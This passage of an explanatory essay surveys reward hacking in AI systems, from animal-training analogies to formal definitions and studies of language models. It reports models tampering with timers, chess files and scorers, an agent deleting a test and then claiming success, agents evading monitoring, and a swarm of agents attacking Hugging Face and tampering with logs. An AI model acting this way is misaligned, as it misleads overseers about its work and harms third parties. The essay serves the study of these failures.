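Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon that learned to drop a coin in a metal box for food. When they gave it two coins, it would not let go, and spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. Making the pigs hungrier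 didn't help. Raccoons handle crayfish and pigs root for food in these same ways, and the Brelands called the shift from trained towards inborn behaviour "instinctive drift".

This is nearly the reverse of reward hacking, because the reward measured what the trainers wanted, but the animals behaved in ways that earned them less of it. The equivalent in a language model would be a habit from pretraining that persists even though it lowers the model's reward. Developers deliberately create a similar tendency to keep earlier behaviour when they penalise a model for drifting from its starting point.

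At McGill University in 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats an hour a day with one lever for food and another for stimulation, and some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. Prediction errors may explain why the rats didn't tire of the stimulation. Food stops causing an error once an animal predicts it, but if the current drives the dopamine neurons that signal the error, directly or through other cells, the signal continues however well the rat predicts the current.

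The rats are the best match of the three because they got the reward signal without the food or water it normally stands for. AI researchers call the equivalent reward tampering, in which a system interferes with whatever computes its score. The match still fails in two respects. Olds and Milner built the rats' shortcut, while an AI system has to find its own. Rats also receive the stimulation, whereas a language model usually doesn't receive its reward as input. The training program uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the model keeps the resulting habits after the rewards stop.

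Trainers at a marine centre in Mississippi wanted to keep their pool clean, so they rewarded their dolphins with fish for each piece of litter they handed in. Anuschka de Rohan reported in the Guardian in 2003 that a dolphin called Kelly hid paper under a rock at the bottom of the pool and tore off one small piece at a time, because a small piece earned as much fish as a large one.

### A definition, and what it rules out

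Joar Skalse and three colleagues made the idea precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward that training uses. Write J for the return that a policy can expect. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

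So moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose π repairs programs and passes 60% of the tests, while π′ rewrites the tests, passes all of them and repairs nothing. The proxy rises from 0.6 to 1 while the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.

Hackable proxies can look much more innocent than this. Here is an invented one that ranks three outcomes correctly and is only slightly too generous to a partial repair:

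| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full repair | 1 | 1 |
| Partial repair | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a cautious agent always makes a partial repair, while a bold one makes a full repair 55% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The bold agent's work has a higher true value on average, 0.55 against 0.5, but the proxy gives the cautious agent a higher score, 0.6 against 0.55. If training turns the bold agent into the cautious one, the score rises even though the work gets worse.

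Skalse and his colleagues proved that this can happen with almost any pair of rewards. If a policy may choose at random with any probabilities, designers can rule out hacking only when one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score, or when both rewards put all policies in the same order. In the table, a proxy of 2, 1 and 0 would be safe because it doubles the true reward. A proxy of 1, 0.501 and 0 would not be safe, because some mixture of full repairs and failures scores higher than a partial repair on the true reward but lower on the proxy. The proof depends on all those mixtures being available. For a finite list of policies, such as the three that each always produce a single outcome, imperfect proxies can be safe.

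The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it or that the harm will be large. In the example, the loss was only 0.05, and the policy with the highest proxy score, which always makes a full repair, is also the best by the true reward. Still, getting a proxy nearly right is not enough to make it safe for every possible policy.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains where the gaps come from, starting with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People want many things from an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but a reward reduces them to one number, so different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a checker that reads only the last line may score a valid proof and a fabricated one the same. Early in training, a higher score usually means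 better work. Later, the policy moves towards unusual outputs, like the "dhdhdhdh" that Karpathy recalled, where the score is least reliable.

Wang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of hack by what the model exploits:

- It can pad answers or flatter the user, because people tended to reward length and agreement.
- It can guess the right result and invent the reasoning.
- It can learn the blind spots of the judge.
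- It can change the surroundings, for instance by rewriting the tests.

Automatic checks prevent models from earning reward through flattery, but the other kinds of reward hacking remain at least partly possible. The survey presents all this as a hypothesis about compression, but it is hard to imagine what would refute it, since every single-number reward compresses something. The hypothesis is more useful for sorting cases than for predicting when hacking will happen.

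### Does a more capable system hack more?

For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of different abilities on flawed rewards in four simulated tasks. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars on a motorway where others were joining from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks helped the traffic merge. Larger ones learned to block the slip road, which raised the average speed because only a few cars stood still while all the others went fast. In several cases the true reward dropped suddenly once agents passed some threshold of ability, so a developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen no warning.

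Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the decline more exactly for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's ratings as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on those ratings, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the true score rose for a while and then fell.

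They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no learning by the language model at all. It writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the reward model likes most. For best-of-n, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and to 0 at d = 4, where the answers are no better than the first one the model would have written. The curve for PPO is similar, with log d in place of the second d.

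Using a larger reward model, or training it on more ratings, delayed the decline. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, which fits poorly with the traffic result. But the two experiments involved different kinds of hack. In the traffic experiment, Pan's larger networks could carry out a strategy that smaller ones had not found. In Gao's experiment, the flaw was a drift in the reward model's scoring, which any model that could write a range of answers could exploit. Greater ability seems to matter most when the hack takes skill.

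### Cheating by language models

By 2025, commercial models were using hacks that took skill. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, the model replaced the functions that measured time with its own code, which reported very short times. In another case, it found the reference answer that the scoring program had already calculated and submitted it as its own.

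The models understood the task. When METR asked, they showed that they knew the user didn't want this behavior, and they rejected cheating as a strategy. A pigeon can't knowingly go against what its trainer wants. Knowing what the user wants and acting on it are separate abilities, and a reward that measures only the score trains a model's actions without regard to what it knows about the user's wishes.

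METR found hacking in about 1–2% of o3's test cases, but the rate was much higher in an experiment that Ward (2026) describes in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. The research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. o3 never won fairly, and in 88% of games it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted this in 36% of its games, which suggests that the newer model cheated more readily. Most of the difference between o3's 1–2% and 88% presumably comes from the task, since the models had no honest way to beat Stockfish.

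Training on very hard problems could teach a model to cheat because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If every attempt in a group is honest and fails, the model learns nothing. But if one attempt cheats and passes the checker, it gets the large advantage of a rare success. So on a problem the model can't solve, training can only strengthen undetected cheating. The effect may spread beyond that problem, since Anthropic has found that learned cheating can carry over to deception and sabotage, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports.

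Some evidence links reward hacking directly to reinforcement learning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check, working out the answer from nearby data or tampering with the grading function. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining on identical tasks, and R1-Zero, which learned to reason entirely from rewards, hacked far more often than V3. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but some of the gap could come from V3's additional training on worked examples of good answers, which R1-Zero never saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5's developer also uses reinforcement learning heavily, so the method doesn't make frequent hacking inevitable.

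AI agents also cheat outside evaluations. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent, assigned to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't convert and then announced that the conversion was complete. Researchers can't tell from logs like these whether rewards taught the agent to do this, but rewarding reports that look finished would teach this behavior.

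### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an automatically scored cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR (2026), which investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In July, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model involved as a research prototype that it never intended for the public. It later wrote that no human had directed the agents' actions.

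The agents put much of their effort into the scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days on joint projects to get the scorer to accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs. As in the chess games, task difficulty mattered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%.

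Fortune interpreted OpenAI's report to mean that the agents cheated on the test and then broke into Hugging Face to cover it up. METR and Redwood concluded that the attack grew out of the work on the scorer. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes them as writing that it seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing the answers. The two accounts of motive overlap, since agents that want to hide a cheat have to know what the scorer checks for. But they suggest different remedies, because an agent that wants to avoid detection will treat any monitor as an obstacle, while one that wants to understand the scorer might leave other monitors alone. The 700 agents involved may not have shared a single motive. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they relied on the company for about $400,000 worth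 of access to AI models.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at the grading instead. Their main point, according to the Romanian outlet Financiarul, which relayed American press reports, is that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the causes.

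A short calculation shows how much the missing penalty matters. Let q be the chance that a cheat goes unnoticed, and c the penalty for a cheat that the scorer catches. A success earns 1 and an honest admission earns 0, so on a task that the agent can't solve, cheating earns on average

q − (1 − q)c

Without a penalty, the expected reward for cheating is q, so cheating is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of succeeding. To make honesty the better choice, c has to be larger than q / (1 − q). If one cheat in ten succeeds, a penalty of 0.12 is enough. If nine in ten succeed, the penalty has to be more than 9, or nine times the reward for a correct solution.

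Knox's explanation is incomplete because ExploitGym was an evaluation, and evaluation grades don't change a model's weights. The grading could influence the agents only if they already tended to pursue high scores and could work out how they would be graded. They would have acquired that tendency in training, presumably from many tasks with similar grading. This is plausible but hard to check from outside. Financiarul reports that AI companies run tens of thousands of such training exercises at once and leave much of the checking to other AI models. In the same report, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that finding every unintended solution has become harder as the number of exercises has grown.

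### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing comparable cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the table below, the figures for the two GPT-6.2 models and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker itself. The other figures come from a news report on the tracker, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

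| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The 25 scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent assigned to free space on a shared system deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. Gray Swan's definition is broad, and some of what it covers could be carelessness. The company keeps the test items private, which prevents developers from training on them but also keeps outsiders from judging them. Faisal adds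 that the company pays for the public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers.

With so few scenarios, small differences mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

Another test gives much higher rates. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11%, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports. That was the lowest rate in the comparison, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Gemini and DeepSeek at 75%, and Grok at 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok on both tests, but each model's rate differs from one test to the other. Some of this difference comes from the choice of tasks and some from wording. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tried OpenAI and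 Anthropic models on four scenarios and found that the results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. A figure such as 0.8% therefore applies only to the set of tasks used to measure it.

Low rates can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. According to Financiarul, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra noted in its reasoning that it was under evaluation in roughly 41–51% of cases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the successor model, which states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. So the model with the best score on Gray Swan's test also often knows when it is being tested. The 0.8% rate may still be mostly real, but the rate alone is not enough to tell.

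These figures complicate the answer that Pan and his colleagues gave in 2022. OpenAI's flagship cheats least, and a model from Google's smaller and cheaper Flash line cheats most, so greater ability doesn't by itself bring more hacking. Developers can evidently train much of it away, or at least the part that shows up in tests. But more capable models can do more damage when they hack. o3 edited a file to win at chess. About a year later, hundreds of agents attacked another company while working on a way to fool a scorer, which o3 could hardly have done. A low rate is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents, since at 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 with cheating.

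### How much of this comes from the animals

This evidence suggests that reward hacking has very little to do with reinforcement learning's origins in animal learning, because other kinds of optimisation have the same problem. Goodhart, an economist, was writing about monetary policy. Best-of-n sampling involves no conditioning, trial-and-error learning or change to the model, yet it still lowered the true score in Gao's experiment. Wang and colleagues expect the same trouble from direct preference optimization, which trains a model straight from people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Given a flawed reward, Bellman's method, which does not come from animal research, would find the flaw that yields the most reward at once, without any learning.

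These methods all strongly optimise a poor measure. The strength of the optimiser explains the differences between cases better than the origin of its methods does. Thorndike's cats, Skinner's pigeons and a language model all learned from reward, but a pigeon in a jacket could not reach the mechanism that released the grain, whereas an agent that can write code can often reach the program that scores it. Animal experiments gave little warning of this problem because the experimenters were much cleverer than their subjects and controlled the whole apparatus, although Kelly the dolphin, who had a little more freedom, did find a flaw.

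Part of the mismatch claim still holds despite this. Behaviourists judged an animal by what it did and ignored its reasons, and rewarding a language model for outcomes does the same. A lucky guess or an undetected cheat earns the same reward as a correctly reasoned answer. This mattered little with pigeons, because nobody cared why a bird pecked at the target as long as it kept pecking. But engineers use outcome rewards for practical reasons rather than out of commitment to behaviourism. A program can check an answer in seconds, while checking the reasoning is slow and expensive.

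## What else a system learns from being rewarded

A dog that sits for a treat may have learned to sit when it hears the word, to do whatever pleases its owner, or to watch the hand that holds the treat. In the kitchen, where the owner always has a treat, all three lessons produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training can't favour one over another. They lead to different behaviour when the owner gives the command empty-handed, or when a stranger silently holds out a biscuit.

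A language model can learn far more things from a reward than a dog can. A model that earns a reward when its program passes the tests may learn to write correct programs, to satisfy whatever checks its work, or to behave like a programmer who cuts corners. Its pretraining data included examples of all three. Many different changes to the model's weights would make the same program more likely, and which one the policy gradient makes depends on what the model already contains.

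### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is perfectly accurate. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. During training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the wall.

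In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. It differs from reward hacking because nothing is wrong with the reward. In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score. The formal definition compares two explanations of the path that the agent takes, one that assumes it has some goal and one that assumes a fixed policy with no goal at all. An agent has misgeneralised, rather than simply failed, if it earns little reward and on average

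p(path | some goal) > p(path | no goal)

The team calculated these probabilities for a small grid world. For games like CoinRun, they inferred the goal from where the agent went.

Counting coins would have been a misleading way to tell whether the agent had learned to seek them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

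In another of Langosco's games, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the team then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Following colour and following shape had earned the same reward in training, so the agent's own tendencies determined which one it followed.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find it anywhere. Varying the training in this way was easy because the experimenters knew which two goals the agent had confused, but nobody has a list of the goals a language model might confuse.

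### Does a trained system want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained by reward usually won't come to want reward. A system wants reward, in his sense, if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

His argument is based on what each update strengthens. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is tracking the rubbish and the bin, so the update strengthens whatever helped it find the rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any tendency to do so. If it now cares about clean floors, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because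 pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

One reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the bin stands in a blue room, training also favours a robot that seeks blue walls. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim in life. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner objects that the proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as the system trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy it.

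Turner's argument can account for the rats that starved while stimulating their own brains, though they seem to contradict it. The experimenters had let the rats find the lever, and each press made them more likely to press again. Turner accepts that the same would happen to an AI system that pressed its reward button early in training. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

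Turner limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post, records an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward really is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward. He also makes two concessions that matter more for present systems. If a system is already thinking about reward when it acts, the update will strengthen those thoughts. Training on very varied tasks may also favour them, because thinking about reward is useful for tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets. He had not yet analysed training that starts from a language model, which has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests.

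### Models that follow the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research found that at least one such training run produced reward-seeking. They use this term for a model acting on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. In one test, they asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

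Written reasoning is an unreliable guide, because a model can follow a grader's wishes without mentioning them. The team therefore changed what models believed and watched whether their behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the Python language), while OpenAI's leaders prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is:

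grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with OpenAI's leaders would have a negative gap.

The team applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. The gap grew during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. The method also passed a check on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

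In one test of honesty, o3 had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Whether the late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded finishing the task or admitting failure. This belief had little effect on the early version.

These findings don't quite refute Turner. The measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, and neither has to care about the reward number itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking, or more so. The findings also fit his mechanism, because a reward can strengthen attention to the grader only in a model that already represents the grader.

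*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports this last point with coding tasks that models could cheat on. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.10 on a test of how well it had learned to model its grader, and cheated 8% of the time. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, scored between 0.60 and 0.65 and cheated 45–50% of the time. Larger models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that modelling the grader caused the cheating.

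### From bad code to bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, when people then asked the model about other things, it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, gave ideas for making money that all involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general malice.

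The model in that experiment only imitated examples and received no reward. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that reward can produce the same effect. They first produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. They then rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers in a single field, and it gave malicious answers to questions outside that field too.

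A grade carries so little information that training could hardly have created a malicious character from nothing. The team suggests that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it from pretraining. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code had made a model malicious, training on 200 harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

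Rewarding wrong answers on purpose is artificial, whereas reward hacking can arise by accident. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers examined whether reward hacking similarly spreads to other behaviour. They first trained a model on factual material about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that had loopholes (summarised in Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

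The first stage may have affected the result by itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that training on documents that discussed hacking without demonstrating it raised or lowered how much a model hacked. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found a milder effect when they trained a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become broadly malicious.

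Outsiders find it hard to check such results in commercial models because developers disclose little about the training. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute studied the effect outside commercial training and released their code and some of the trained models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*).

### Giving permission to cheat

Anthropic's researchers found that they could limit the spread by describing the hack as permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, developers prompt the model to produce the unwanted behaviour or tell it that the behaviour is acceptable. In ordinary use, without that prompt, the behaviour is much rarer.

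Kamin's blocking experiment suggests an explanation for this. His rats learned almost nothing about a light when a noise already predicted the shock. Similarly, if the prompt already accounts for the cheating, training has little left to change. Suppose training will push the rate of cheating to 90%. If a model starts at 5%, training has to add 85 points, and the changes needed to do that may affect everything else the model does. If the prompt alone raises the rate to 80%, training has to add only 10 points. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical sketch of the method. It also reports that the more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the less of it remained afterwards, which fits this explanation.

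Inoculation confines the behaviour without removing it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under a prompt that described a malicious, evil assistant. The models later behaved well with no prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malicious behaviour back. Prompts that only mentioned writing code, even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

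Finding a suitable prompt can be difficult too. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to bring out the bad behaviour they described, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings and got the best results from one that asked the model to play a wicked adviser.

Permission to reward hack also seems to work better in the prompt than as background knowledge. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then rewarded the models for passing deliberately incorrect tests on 103 coding problems. A model could pass by making its program quit before any test ran, or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Perhaps the models had learned the statement that hacking is harmless without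 applying it to their own conduct.

### Hacker Opus

In a later Anthropic study, bad behavior spread much less. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten, it cheated in dozens of ways and repeated the attack in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. But on tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

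The researchers could get the model to do these things only by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. The misconduct stayed within graded settings, but this exception is still serious because almost any request could become a graded one. A coding agent works with test suites all day, and someone with bad intentions could claim to be grading it. The blog gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often the exception occurred or how large a difference between the two models the tests could have missed.

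The blog also describes two guesses about where the boundary lies. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist separates reflexes from plans. A model that learned a clickbait style in training will use it everywhere without thinking, even after a user objects. A plan to hack a grader depends on reasoning about a particular situation, and in most other situations the same reasoning wouldn't lead the model to hack anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws the line between automatic graders, which a model can hack, and looser graders, which it can only flatter or game. Users are more like the looser graders, so he expects subtler misconduct towards them.

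### Flattering the easily swayed

Eleven small models did learn this subtler kind of misconduct in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, April 2026). The study used GRPO to train models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions, and rewarded them for satisfying simulated users. Half of the users were easily swayed and wanted approval for a bad idea, while the other half were more cautious. The trained system replied "Go for it!" when one user, an aspiring fashion model, asked whether to take up smoking to stay thin.

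The team scored each answer for harm, measured how much worse the model treated the easily swayed users, and compared this gap with model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that larger models always had a larger gap, and −1 that they always had a smaller one.

| Setting | How the model could recognise an easily swayed user | Correlation of size with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Life coach discussing existing problems | The prompt described the user's character | −0.84 |
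| General assistant asked about a new risky habit | The user's writing style | +0.81 |
| General assistant asked about politics | The user's writing style | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as life coaches but more harmful as general assistants. Further tests traced this reversal to the role and to how openly the prompt identified vulnerable users. Plausibly, the therapist role triggered the larger models' safety training, while only they could read hints well enough to exploit users whose vulnerability was only hinted at. Most standard safety tests failed to predict which models would behave harmfully, but a test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, did predict which would give harmful advice about risky habits. Eleven models are few for such conclusions, and language models played the users, the judge and the examiner.

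The study also found that a model's earlier safety training protects it better when it learns from its own answers. The study used groups of five answers, so a harmful reply with a 1% chance of appearing turns up in only about 5% of groups, and reward can't strengthen it until it appears. An earlier experiment collected 160 replies at a time and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. At the same 1% rate, at least one harmful reply appears among the 160 about 80% of the time, and if users like it, it goes into training. Imitating answers from elsewhere removes the protection altogether. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found that safety training reduced emergent misalignment when they used reward but made no real difference when they used fixed examples.

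### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI's June 2026 study of "beneficial traits" tested whether a narrow good lesson can spread the way a narrow bad one can. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with invented conversations from 12 fields. These tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. In one example, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing but only on ordinary data.

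The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including ones on deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on 3 evaluations.

In a further experiment, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain, though much cheating remained. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this transfer at first surprised them. In another experiment, they kept the mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, and found no significant gain on any of the ten evaluations they checked. Training on the conversations was therefore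 not enough to produce the gains without rewarding the traits.

Part of the trait-trained model's advantage may have come from refusing more often. It refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the comparison model. But it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only cases in which neither model refused. It may also have recognised tests and behaved better in them. It did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, where that is less likely, but the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

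The team also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see whether the good behaviour would last. One score for general alignment fell by 0.07 in the trait-trained model and by 0.46 in a model without that training. However, the second model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

Good behaviour learned in one setting does not always extend to another. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces misbehaviour by the company's Claude 4 models largely to alignment training that consisted almost entirely of chat. This training had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not carry over to agents that used tools. When Anthropic put a smaller model through a reduced version of the training, misconduct in agent tests fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

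### When a lesson stays local

Many of these results fit one pattern, in which what a model learns stays limited to the training situation if that situation provides an innocent or special reason for the behaviour. A prompt that permits cheating provides such a reason, and a visible grader may too. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model in the original experiments could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming malicious in general. There is no such reason for planting the same flaws in an unsuspecting user's program, and people who write about such acts usually attribute them to bad people.

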